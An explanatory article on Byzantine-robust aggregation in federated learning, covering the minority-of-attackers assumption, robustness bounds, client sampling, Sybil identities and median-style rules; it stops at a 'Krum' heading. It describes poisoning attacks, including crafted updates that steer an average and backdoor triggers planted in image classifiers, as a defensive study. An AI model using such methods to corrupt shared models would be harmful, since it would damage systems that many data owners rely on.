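# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning and the assumption that attackers are a minority

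## Federated learning and why averaging is unsafe

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the changes to the model's parameters. The server then combines the changes from all the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind.

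Byzantine-robust aggregation deals with clients that send false updates, whether by fault or by malice. Most of its methods assume that fewer than half of the clients do this, and treat agreement among most clients as a guide to the truth. Even if that assumption is enough to keep the model safe, the server needs further assumptions to identify the attackers.

### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of training into five steps. The server first selects some of the available clients. These clients download the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, typically making a series of small adjustments that reduce the model's errors, and sends back an update, which is the vector of resulting parameter changes. The server then aggregates the updates into one vector.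 Finally, it applies that vector to the shared model.

The function that the server uses in the fourth step is the aggregation rule. In the original algorithm, Federated Averaging, it is a weighted average. If client k trained on m_k examples, and the n clients in the round trained on M examples between them, then client k's update Δ_k has weight m_k/M:

new model = old model + (m₁/M)Δ₁ + (m₂/M)Δ₂ + … + (mₙ/M)Δₙ

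McMahan and colleagues average the clients' finished models instead of their updates, which comes to the same thing because the weights sum to one.

The number of clients varies widely. Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices per round as typical for phones. Where the clients are organisations, they give 2 to 100 in total, most of which take part in every round. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has used somewhat more phones per round. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model that trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. About 8.5 million phones contributed, so the average phone took part in little more than two rounds, which leaves little history for judging it.

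The server cannot check an update against the data that produced it, because federated learning is designed to keep that data away from the server. People type passwords on their phones, and companies may have legal or commercial reasons not to share records. The server also has difficulty confirming that a client ran the program it received, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) lists verifying client-side work among the unsolved difficulties of deployed systems. The server must also rely on each client to report its example count m_k honestly. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of cheating in which a client trains on a small dataset but claims it is a large one to collect rewards.

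Some systems also hide individual updates from the server, because an update can leak information about the data. Gboard's older system used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Plain averaging needs only that sum, but a rule that compares one client's update with another's cannot work from it. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) lists robust aggregation of encrypted updates, which attempts to both keep updates private and resist malicious clients, as a separate research direction. In Google's newer system, according to Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted training data to server hardware whose contents the operator cannot read, and the training runs there. A hostile phone can then no longer compose its own update, though it can still upload false data.

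### Byzantine clients

The word "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, the study of systems in which many computers cooperate by exchanging messages. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, pictured an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan, but some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". The procedure must bring all loyal generals to the same plan regardless, and a few traitors must not be able to make it a bad plan. For that last requirement the paper already has the remedy on which most federated defences rest: a majority vote, or a median where the values have an order. (In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport recalls that the generals were Albanian at first, until a colleague pointed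 out that there were Albanians in the world outside Albania.)

The paper's best-known result, that more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal when messages are unsigned, does not carry over to federated learning with a single trusted server. The generals need that many because a traitor can tell different generals different things. A client has only one server to lie to, so it is enough for more than half of the clients to be honest. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) includes both limits, in a design that runs several copies of the server because some may be Byzantine. It needs at least 3f + 1 copies of the server to withstand f Byzantine copies, but only 2f + 1 clients to withstand f Byzantine clients.

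A Byzantine client is one that may send anything. The cause may be a deliberate attack, but *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) also lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data. Because a guarantee must hold in the worst case, the usual threat model assumes that attackers know the aggregation rule, know the honest clients' updates when they choose their own, and may collude. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) also assumes that they know every data sample in the system and the random numbers that the server draws. The attackers do not control the server, and they control at most f of the n clients.

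Attackers do know the current model, since every selected client downloads it, but few could read the updates from strangers' phones. Assuming that they can is a deliberate exaggeration, because a defence that works against the stronger attacker also works against the weaker one. The drawback is that a rule may fail in theory against an attacker that no real system will face.

### One client is enough

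Against a Byzantine client, plain averaging has no protection whatever. Blanchard and colleagues prove this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, another version of the same 2017 work, for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights. The proof takes three lines:

1. Let the rule be F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where Vᵢ is the update from client i and no weight λᵢ is zero. Let client n be the attacker, and let U be any vector at all.
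2. The attacker sends Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.
3. Then λₙVₙ equals U minus all the honest terms, the honest terms cancel, and F = U.

Five clients with equal weights train a model with a single parameter. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which sum to 4. The fifth is an attacker that wants the average to be −1, so that the model moves as far as it would under the honest average of 1, but in the opposite direction. It sends 5 × (−1) − 4 = −9, and the average is (4 − 9)/5 = −1. An attacker with only a rough estimate of the other updates' sum can get nearly the same result. If it estimates 4.2, it sends −9.2 and the average is −1.04.

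Adding honest clients does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can compensate by sending a more extreme value. In a round of 6,500 phones where 6,499 send 1, the attacker can make the average −1 by sending −12,999.

Such a number is easy to spot, and the proof applies only when the weights are fixed and updates can be any size. It does not cover a server that shrinks every update to some maximum length or discards absurd ones, because that server is no longer computing a weighted average of this kind. Avent and colleagues remark that an adversary with one client may be insignificant among phones but could have enormous impact among a few organisations. This is reasonable if the attacker has to keep its updates to an ordinary size, but it is wrong for plain averaging without such a limit, where one phone in 6,500 is enough to have that impact.

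### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse in general. The −9 above is one example. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) includes two other standard attacks, in which malicious clients reverse the sign of their updates or add random noise to them.

A targeted attack changes the model's answers only on chosen inputs or classes. It is called a backdoor when a chosen feature of the input triggers the wrong answer. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to an image classifier's training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model recognises cars and birds as well as before, but it classifies a green car with the mark as a bird. The feature can also occur naturally. If the model learns to call every green car a bird, nobody has to alter the picture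 when the model is in use.

In label flipping, a malicious client changes the labels in its own data and then trains as instructed. The method can serve targeted or untargeted attacks. The 2025 clustering paper changes label c out of C classes to C − c − 1, so with the ten handwritten digits a 0 becomes a 9 and a 3 becomes a 6. The paper calls this attack "targeted", although with ten classes it falsifies every label and should damage the model's performance overall. P V and colleagues make a more useful distinction, in which swapping specific labels is targeted and shuffling labels at random is untargeted. Under their definition, relabelling only 3s as 8s would be a targeted attack.

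Label flipping corrupts the data, while sign reversal corrupts the update directly. The difference does not matter for a defence that tolerates arbitrary updates, since false data can harm the shared model only through the update it produces. Avent and colleagues leave open which malicious updates an attacker could produce by corrupting data alone, and they cite evidence that data poisoning is weaker than corrupting updates directly.

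### Limiting the harm and naming the culprits

Blanchard and colleagues mention that an easy way around their result is to give the attacker's update a weight of zero, but the server would first have to know which client is the attacker. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) divides defences into robust aggregation and filtering. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that reduces the influence of outliers. Filtering tries to identify suspicious clients and excludes them before the server averages the rest.

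In robust aggregation, the server tries to estimate the average of the honest updates from a collection that includes false ones. It succeeds if the estimate is close enough, even if it doesn't identify the attackers. For example, the median of the five numbers above (−9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1) is 1.0, exactly the honest average. In this case the server could also correctly identify the sender of −9 as the attacker. If the attacker had sent 0.95 instead, the median would still be 1.0, but the server could not tell from the five numbers which one was false. The estimate would remain robust because an update so close to the others can do little harm to a single parameter.

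An operator who detects attackers can bar them from later rounds, refuse to pay them, or look for other machines under the same control. But partial detection does not make averaging robust. If a filter removes five of six attackers and the server then takes a plain average, the proof still applies to the one that remains.

### Four measures

Experiments on these defences report up to four numbers. One is accuracy on ordinary inputs, the share of correct answers on clean test data. It reveals untargeted damage, but it can stay high even when the model has a backdoor.

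Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs, such as pictures with the trigger, for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Papers define it slightly differently. *MARS* (2025) counts all samples with triggers, whereas *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) excludes inputs whose true label is already the attacker's target. With ten equally common classes, an unattacked model that classifies every input correctly scores 10 per cent under the first definition and zero under the second.

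The other two measures concern filters. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of malicious clients that a filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a filter can catch every attacker by flagging everyone or avoid false positives by flagging no one. For example, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, measured both rates at zero for a published filter called DeepSight under every attack they tried. All of these numbers except accuracy come from simulations, because computing them requires knowing the trigger or the identity of the attackers, and the operator of a real system knows neither.

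The same experiments show that a rule can do well on attack success and detection while still rejecting many honest clients. Bouchiha and Blanc had 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, and tested Multi-Krum, a rule that averages a fixed number of updates, here the 13 closest to their neighbours. Against a backdoor attack on a model that classifies pictures of clothing, the attack success rate stayed under 10 per cent and the detection rate was 96 per cent, but the rule also rejected about 26 per cent of honest clients. Keeping 13 of 20 updates means rejecting 7 in every round, whether or not they are malicious, and in this test the attackers behaved honestly until about round 60 of 100. The false-positive rate was 35 per cent (7 of 20) with no malicious clients and 7 per cent (1 of 14 honest clients) with attackers active from the start. Bouchiha and Blanc attribute the higher rate under late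 attacks to the attackers having more time to blend in, but the fixed quota explains most of it.

A filter without a quota can also flag honest clients as attackers, because their data differ. This heterogeneity (also known as non-IID data) makes honest clients' updates differ even when every client follows the program. People type different things, for example, so an update may stand out because its sender is hostile or only because its sender is unusual.

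## The minority assumption and why one half is the limit

The median gave the right answer in the example with −9 because four of the five clients were honest. In general, the minority assumption is that at most f of the n clients whose updates the server combines are Byzantine, where f is less than n/2. With 11 clients, f can be at most 5. With 10, it can be at most 4, because an even split violates the assumption.

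The number f is an assumed upper limit, and the actual number of Byzantine clients may be lower. The server cannot identify which clients are Byzantine, so a guarantee has to hold whichever n − f clients are honest. It also has to hold for each set of updates the server combines, which requires more than an honest majority among all registered clients.

### Why an even split defeats every rule

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter. Five send 0 and five send 1, and one of these groups is honest while the other is malicious. The correct answer is the value the honest group sent, but the server receives the same ten numbers whichever group is honest. A fixed rule therefore gives the same output in both cases, and that output is wrong in at least one of them. An output of 0.5 is wrong in both. The attackers also control how far apart the two values are. If they send 1,000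 instead of 1, any rule's output is at least 500 away from the correct answer in at least one of the two cases.

This argument applies to any aggregation rule, and watching the clients for longer doesn't help. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) prove the limit for a whole course of training, starting with two clients, one of them Byzantine. Each honest client has a loss function, which gives the model's error on that client's data for each setting of the parameters. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to finish within a distance ε of the best setting for the honest client. The Byzantine client copies the honest client's loss function, shifts it sideways by slightly more than 2ε, and behaves exactly as an honest client with the shifted function would. The server can't tell from the messages which client is honest, and no single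 answer lies within ε of both best settings, so the algorithm can't meet its guarantee. The argument extends to larger numbers of clients whenever f is at least n/2.

The proof covers deterministic algorithms. A rule that tossed a coin to decide which group to believe would still leave the attackers in control of half the rounds. A more important condition is that the server receives only the updates. If it also had trusted data, it could test how each group's updates affect the model.

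The tie breaks if one client switches from 1 to 0. Suppose six clients now send 0, four send 1, and the server knows that f is at most 4. The six cannot all be malicious, so at least two of the zeros are honest. But the server still cannot tell whether the four ones are malicious. All six zeros may be honest, or four of them may come from attackers while the other two zeros and all four ones are honest. An honest majority removes the complete symmetry of the even split, but the smaller ambiguity that remains limits how accurate any rule can be.

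### The robustness coefficient

To measure that limit, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the robustness coefficient κ* of an aggregation rule F as the largest value that the following ratio can take:

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ÷ [ (1/|S|) Σ_{i in S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the updates, S is any group of n − f clients that could be the honest ones, |S| is its size and x̄_S is the average of its updates. The numerator is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average. The denominator is the variance of the honest updates, which is their average squared distance from the honest average. The maximum runs over every possible collection of updates and every choice of S, because neither is available to the server in advance. A coefficient of 4 means the output is never more than two standard deviations of the honest updates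 away from the honest average.

The plain average has an infinite coefficient because one attacker can move it any distance while the honest variance stays the same. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) had earlier defined the coefficient as any number large enough to bound the ratio. Bareilles and colleagues take the smallest such number, so that each rule has exactly one coefficient that users can compare with those of other rules.

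No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* uses the same zeros and ones as above:

1. Let n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1.
2. The clients that sent 0 may be exactly the honest ones. Their variance is then zero, so a rule with a finite coefficient must return 0.
3. Alternatively, f of the zeros may come from attackers. The honest updates are then the other n − 2f zeros and all f ones. Their average is f/(n − f), and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².
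4. The updates have not changed, so the rule still returns 0. Its squared error is f²/(n − f)², and dividing by the variance gives f/(n − 2f).

In the even split, where f is exactly n/2, step 3 leaves no honest zeros. The honest clients all sent 1, so their variance is zero, but the rule returned 0. No finite coefficient multiplied by that variance can bound the error.

For 100 clients the bound takes these values:

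| Byzantine clients (f) | Lowest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f) | Same limit as a distance, in multiples of the honest spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/98 ≈ 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10/80 = 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 40/20 = 2 | 1.4 |
| 49 | 49/2 = 24.5 | 4.9 |

Going from 40 attackers to 49 multiplies the coefficient by about twelve. With more clients, the coefficient rises even more steeply just before one half, reaching at least 5,000 with 5,000 attackers among 10,001 clients. A guarantee "for any minority" therefore still formally holds close to the limit, but it is very weak there.

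At the other end of the table the bound is small but not zero. Suppose 99 clients send 0 and one sends 1. The rule has to return 0, in case the client that sent 1 is the attacker. If the attacker is instead among the 99, the honest average is 1/99, so the attacker has caused an error of 1/99 by sending the same value as nearly everyone else.

### A minority of all clients and a minority in each round

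A server that works with phones combines updates from a small sample of them, so an honest majority among all the clients does not guarantee one in every round. Suppose the server draws 10 clients at random from a large population in which a share q is malicious. The chance that at least half of the ten are malicious is a binomial sum:

P(5 or more of 10) = Σ C(10, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10

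C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of ten. With q = 0.1, the terms for five, six and seven attackers are 0.00149, 0.00014 and 0.00001, and the rest are negligible. The total is about 0.16 per cent. With q = 0.3, the terms for five to nine attackers are 0.103, 0.037, 0.009, 0.001 and 0.0001, which total about 15 per cent, or roughly one round in seven.

The 0.16 per cent chance applies to each round, so the risk accumulates during training. Over 500 rounds, the chance that at least one lacks an honest majority is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)⁵⁰⁰, or about 56 per cent. In such a round the attackers can control the rule's output, and a single round may be enough to ruin the model. The extreme case is a server that samples one client per round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, point out that its chance of never drawing a Byzantine client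 in T rounds is (1 − q)ᵀ. If q, the malicious share of clients, is 10 per cent, that chance falls to about half of one per cent after 50 rounds.

The remedy is to sample more clients. Allouah and colleagues derive a sample size that is large enough to keep the attackers below half in all T rounds with probability at least p:

sample size = ln(4T/(1 − p)) ÷ D, rounded up, plus 2, where D = ½ ln(1/(2q)) + ½ ln(1/(2(1 − q)))

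D measures how far the malicious share, q, is from one half. When q = 0.1, D is 0.511. With 500 rounds and p = 0.99, the logarithm is ln 200,000 ≈ 12.2. Dividing this by D gives about 23.9, so the server should sample 24 + 2 = 26 clients per round. Tripling the number of rounds raises this only to 29. The malicious share matters far more, because D falls to zero as q approaches one half. At 30 per cent malicious, the formula gives about 140 clients per round.

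These numbers overestimate how many clients the server must sample per round. Summing the binomial terms directly for the 10 per cent case gives about 17 clients instead of 26. In one experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training on handwritten characters failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 per round, while the formula gives 57. The risk is negligible in very large rounds. With the 6,500 phones per round of Google's Japanese keyboard model, the chance of losing the honest majority would be below one in 100 trillion even if 45 per cent of all phones were malicious. These calculations assume that the server samples clients uniformly at random, but a real server can sample only from available clients, and an attacker can keep its own machines available at all hours.

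Training can fail quickly when few clients take part in each round. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, simulated 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, with 10 per cent taking part in each round. If each client joins independently, as in their algorithm, attackers make up at least half of the participants in about 19 per cent of rounds. The two standard training methods they tested both used a robust aggregation rule, but collapsed within the first pass over the data when learning to classify small photographs. At 50 per cent participation, on the easier task of recognising digits, the same methods lasted a few passes longer.

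Otsuka and colleagues' method restores the overall proportion of attackers. The server stores each client's momentum, a running average of the updates that client has sent. In each round it combines fresh values from the participants with the stored values of everyone else, so that attackers are again 5 of 25. This gave the best accuracy in most of their tests, but their convergence proof covers far fewer attackers. In their worked example, the permitted share is less than 0.2 per cent at this level of participation. The method also needs clients that return often. With phones that return as rarely as those behind Google's Japanese model, most of the stored values would be badly out of date.

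### Guessing the number of attackers

Many rules need a value for f, the number of Byzantine clients, but the server doesn't know it and has to guess. The trimmed mean, for example, drops the g largest and g smallest values of each parameter, where g is the server's guess, and averages the rest. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes what happens when g differs from f.

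Guessing too few attackers can remove the guarantee altogether. Suppose 89 of 100 clients are honest and send 0, while 11 attackers send a huge value v. A server that guesses 10 attackers drops ten of the attackers' values and ten of the zeros, then averages the remaining 80. One of these is still v, so the result is v/80, which the attackers can make as large as they like, just as they could with plain averaging. The median requires no guess and tolerates any minority of attackers.

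Overestimating the number of attackers does limited harm. Chen and colleagues prove that if a rule is built to withstand g attackers and there are actually f ≤ g among the n clients, its coefficient is at least g/(n − f − g). They also construct a rule that comes within a constant factor of this bound, so the bound roughly describes what the best rule can achieve. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the bound is 0.125 for a correct guess, 0.29 for a guess of 20 and 1.2 for a guess of 49. Even with no attackers, a server that prepares for 49 faces a bound of 49/51, or 0.96, because a rule that must be ready to ignore 49 dissenting clients will also ignore 49 honest clients who happen to have different data.

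Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 16 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that the trained model classified correctly when the clients' data were nearly alike and when they differed strongly. Random guessing would get 10 per cent right.

| Server's guess | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, different data | 4 attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, different data |
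|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

When the clients had similar data, guessing three attackers instead of four lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while guessing seven lowered it by less than two. This suggests that a server in doubt should guess high, but doing so can lower accuracy much more when the clients' data differ. In that case, with no attackers present, preparing for seven reduced accuracy from 65.6 to 43.4 per cent. An operator who sees only the 43.4 per cent cannot tell how much of the loss is due to attackers and how much to the defence.

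Sampling makes the number of attackers even harder to guess, because it varies from round to round and the server has to prepare for a bad round. If 10 per cent of the population is malicious and each round has 10 clients, there is one attacker per round on average, but a guess of one would be too low in 26 per cent of rounds. A guess of four, the largest that the minority assumption allows, would be too low in 0.16 per cent of rounds.

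### Fake identities

The minority assumption concerns the number of clients, but one attacker can run many clients by registering false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to doubt that honest clients will be in the majority, and its method keeps a list of candidate models instead of relying on one.

Against 1,000 honest clients, an attacker needs 1,000 fake ones to reach one half of the population. If rounds are small, it needs far fewer to deprive some of them of an honest majority. With 429 fake clients it controls 30 per cent of the population, and about 15 per cent of ten-client rounds then have no honest majority. Whether this is realistic depends on how hard it is to register a client. A group of ten hospitals knows its members, so an outsider cannot simply pose as several more. An app that accepts anyone with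 an account is much more vulnerable. Every aggregation rule assumes an honest majority, so the operator has to secure one beforehand by controlling who may join.

### From a minority of attackers to their detection

Suppose all of this is in order: registration is secure, rounds are large and the guess is high enough. It is tempting to conclude that the server can now find the attackers by looking for the updates that disagree with most of the others. Written out in full, that argument has four premises:

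1. Attackers are a minority of the clients whose updates the server combines.
2. Honest updates lie close together.
3. A harmful update lies measurably outside the honest ones.
4. The filter's errors are tolerable when attackers are rare.

Therefore, the filter removes the attackers and keeps the honest clients.

The minority assumption is only premise 1, and what follows from it is a limit on harm. *Fixing by Mixing* carries this limit over from a single round to the trained model. The relevant quantity is the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness in which the model's error changes as its parameters change. At a point where training has nothing left to improve, the gradient is zero. If the server uses a rule with coefficient κ and each honest client sends its exact gradient, the training ends at a model that satisfies

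squared length of the honest clients' average gradient ≤ 4κG² + a term that shrinks to zero as training continues

G² bounds the variance of the honest gradients, so it measures heterogeneity. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, a rule that reached the lowest possible coefficient, 0.125, would have a permanent term of 0.5G². With 49 attackers, the lowest possible coefficient would give a term of 98G². The harm is bounded in both cases, but the bound is a multiple of G², so the model can still be poor if the honest gradients vary widely. No algorithm can avoid some error of this kind when honest clients' data differ.

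The limit on harm is therefore of little use without premise 2. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using gradients. They ask how far the best model for a group of n − f clients moves when up to f of those clients drop out. If it can move by more than ε, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within ε of the honest optimum, even though attackers are a minority. If it never moves by more than ε, an answer within 2ε is achievable, although the algorithm in their proof is too slow for practical use. Honest clients must therefore be partly redundant, meaning that the others' data would lead to nearly the same model without them. In their idealised setting, this redundancy is exact when every client's data come from the same distribution, which they note is rare in practice.

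Premise 1 does not imply that the server can detect attackers. Suppose that at most 10 of 100 clients are malicious, and that 90 clients send 0 and 10 send 1. A filter removes the ten that sent 1, and the server averages the remaining updates and gets 0. If those ten were the attackers, the filter has a detection rate of 100 per cent and a false-positive rate of zero. But they may be honest clients with unusual data, and the ten attackers may be among the clients that sent 0. The detection rate is then zero, and the filter has removed 10 of the 90 honest clients, or 11 per cent. The honest average is 0.11, so the server's answer of 0 is only slightly wrong, and its error exactly equals the lower bound. The aggregation is as robust as it can be in both cases, even though the filter catches no attackers in the second.

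In the most extreme version of premise 2, all honest clients would be certain to send exactly the same update. The server could then look for the update sent by more than half of all clients. Because attackers are a minority, at least one of its senders must be honest, so every honest client must have sent it, and anyone who sent something else must be malicious. An attacker could escape detection only by sending the correct update, which would do no harm. Premises 2 and 3 would hold perfectly, and the filter would make no errors, so the argument would not need premise 4.

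Honest updates in federated learning differ from one another, so an attacker can send harmful updates that stay within the honest spread. Otsuka and colleagues explain that small errors in a consistent direction can accumulate over the rounds until training fails, even though each one is no larger than the ordinary variation among honest updates. Premise 3 is false for such an attacker, however few clients it controls.

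Premise 4 concerns the harm caused by filtering mistakes. When honest clients greatly outnumber attackers, a filter with a low false-positive rate may still exclude more honest clients than malicious ones. The honest clients most likely to be mistaken for attackers are those whose data no other client has. In their paper on sampling, Allouah and colleagues warn that filtering out outliers may discard the perspectives of minorities whose data differ from the norm.

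## Median-based and distance-based rules

An aggregation rule can use an honest majority in two ways. Median-based rules take a central value among the updates and never decide which clients are honest. Distance-based rules accept clients whose updates are close to many others and reject the rest. Most of these rules date from 2017 and 2018, but researchers still compare new defences with them. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) compares a new method with six existing ones, with 9 malicious clients out of 25. The new method had the best accuracy in only 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack.

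In a small example with one parameter, nine clients each send a value. Seven are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.04. The two malicious clients both send 100. The plain average of all nine values is 207.3/9, or about 23.

### The coordinate-wise median

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. If xᵢₖ is client i's value for parameter k, the rule returns, for every k,

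median of x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, …, xₙₖ

With nine values the median is the fifth in order, which is 1.1 in the example.

The rule relies on the majority when it picks the middle value. At least half of the n values are as high as the median or higher. Because f is less than n/2, the attackers cannot have sent all of these, so at least one honest value is as high as the median. The same argument shows that at least one honest value is as low. The median therefore lies between two honest values, however extreme the malicious ones are. (With an even number of clients, the median is the midpoint of the two middle values, and the argument applies to each of them.)

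Adding more malicious clients to the seven honest ones shows where this protection ends:

| Malicious clients sending 100 | All clients | Plain average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 23.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 11 | 37.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 13 | 46.7 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 14 | 50.5 | 50.65 |
| 8 | 15 | 53.8 | 100 |

Up to six attackers can push the median no higher than 1.3, the highest honest value, even if they each send a million. Seven attackers sending 100 would move it to halfway between 1.3 and 100, and seven sending a million would move it to about 500,000.

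Attackers do not need extreme values to have this limited effect. If the original two attackers send 1.3 instead of 100, the median is still 1.1, because it depends only on which side of it their values fall. The median of the honest clients alone is 1.0, so the attackers cause only a small bias, but the median does not show which clients they are.

Taking the median of each parameter separately can also produce a vector that resembles no client's update. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is zero for every parameter and the model does not change, although the average update is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

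Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how accurate a model trained with the median can be when every honest client has m examples from the same distribution. For well-behaved loss functions with a single best setting, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the trained model's distance from the best one is of the order of

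(f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm) + 1/m

The first term comes from the attackers, and the second is the ordinary sampling error from having only nm examples. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid these two. The third term arises because the median of a lopsided set of values differs from its average, even when every client is honest. It can be the largest of the three. With 10,000 clients, 100 examples each and 1 per cent of clients malicious, the terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01.

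The proof behind this formula also requires more than four honest clients for every model parameter, so a model with a million parameters would need over four million honest clients in each round. The median can work with far fewer. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues used 40 clients to train a simple classifier with thousands of parameters, and two of the clients flipped their labels. Plain averaging reached 88.0 per cent accuracy without the attack and 76.8 per cent with it, while the median reached 87.2 per cent under attack.

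### The trimmed mean

With the f largest and f smallest values dropped, the trimmed mean of one parameter's sorted values x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ is

(x₍f+1₎ + … + x₍n−f₎) ÷ (n − 2f)

*Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation* (2026) gives this definition for f below n/2. At n/2 the rule would discard every value and divide by zero. In the example, the server drops 0.8, 0.9 and both 100s, then averages the remaining five values to get 1.12.

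A malicious value can remain after trimming, but *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) points out that it must lie within the range of the honest values. Suppose a remaining value were higher than every honest value. The f values that the server cut from the top would be at least as high, so they would be malicious too. That would make f + 1 malicious clients, one more than the assumption allows.

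If the attackers send 1.3, the result is again 1.12. The server drops two of the three 1.3s, regardless of who sent them, and the honest 0.8 and 0.9 as before. Trimming therefore doesn't reliably identify malicious clients. It removes 2f values for every parameter although at most f clients are malicious, and it may drop a client's value for one parameter but keep that client's value for another.

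Trimming gives the remaining values more weight. *Dangerous Liaisons* proves that changing one client's value moves the trimmed mean by at most 1/(n − 2f) of the change. In the example, that is one fifth, compared with one ninth for the plain average. If a malicious client's value survives trimming, a small change to it therefore moves the result almost twice as far as it would move the plain average.

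In Yin and colleagues' analysis, the trimmed mean avoids the median's 1/m term and so comes close to the best possible accuracy. However, its proof requires very large values from honest participants to be rarer than the median's proof does. The trimmed mean showed no advantage in the digit experiment, where it reached 86.9 per cent accuracy.

### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as a single point in space. It returns the point z that minimises

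‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖

With one parameter this is the ordinary median. Minimising the squared distances instead would give the plain average.

A short proof shows how an honest majority limits the error. Let c be the average of the honest updates, R the sum of their distances from c, and D the distance from c to z.

1. Moving from c to z brings the point closer to each malicious update by at most D. The total distance to malicious updates therefore falls by at most fD.
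2. The total distance to the honest updates is R at c and at least (n − f)D − R at z. It therefore rises by at least (n − f)D − 2R.
3. Since z minimises the overall total, the rise cannot exceed the fall, so (n − f)D − 2R ≤ fD.
4. Rearranging gives D ≤ 2R/(n − 2f). This step needs n − 2f to be positive, which is the minority assumption.

With f attackers among n clients, the distance from the geometric median to the average of the honest updates is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the honest updates' average distance from that same average. With two attackers among nine clients, the factor is 2.8.

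*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) proves the same factor for the geometric median, but its bound for the coordinate-wise median is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. This makes the guarantee a thousand times weaker for a model with a million parameters. The extra factor depends on how the honest clients' spread is measured. It disappears in the robustness coefficient, which uses squared distances, because these add up across parameters. Both medians have a coefficient of at most 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))², or about 5.1 with 10 attackers among 100 clients.

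The geometric median has no general closed-form formula, so the server has to approximate it. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) cites a method whose running time grows almost in proportion to input size.

Some designs divide the clients into groups, average within each group and take the median of the group averages. Averaging reduces the noise in honest updates, but it also lets each attacker corrupt a whole group. Suppose the nine clients form three groups: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0; then 1.0, 1.1, 100; then 1.2, 1.3, 100. The group averages are 0.9, 34.0 and 34.2, and their median is 34.0. The two attackers are a minority of the clients, but they have corrupted a majority of the groups. Yin and colleagues object that the grouped median in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* fails if every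 group contains one attacker.

### Krum

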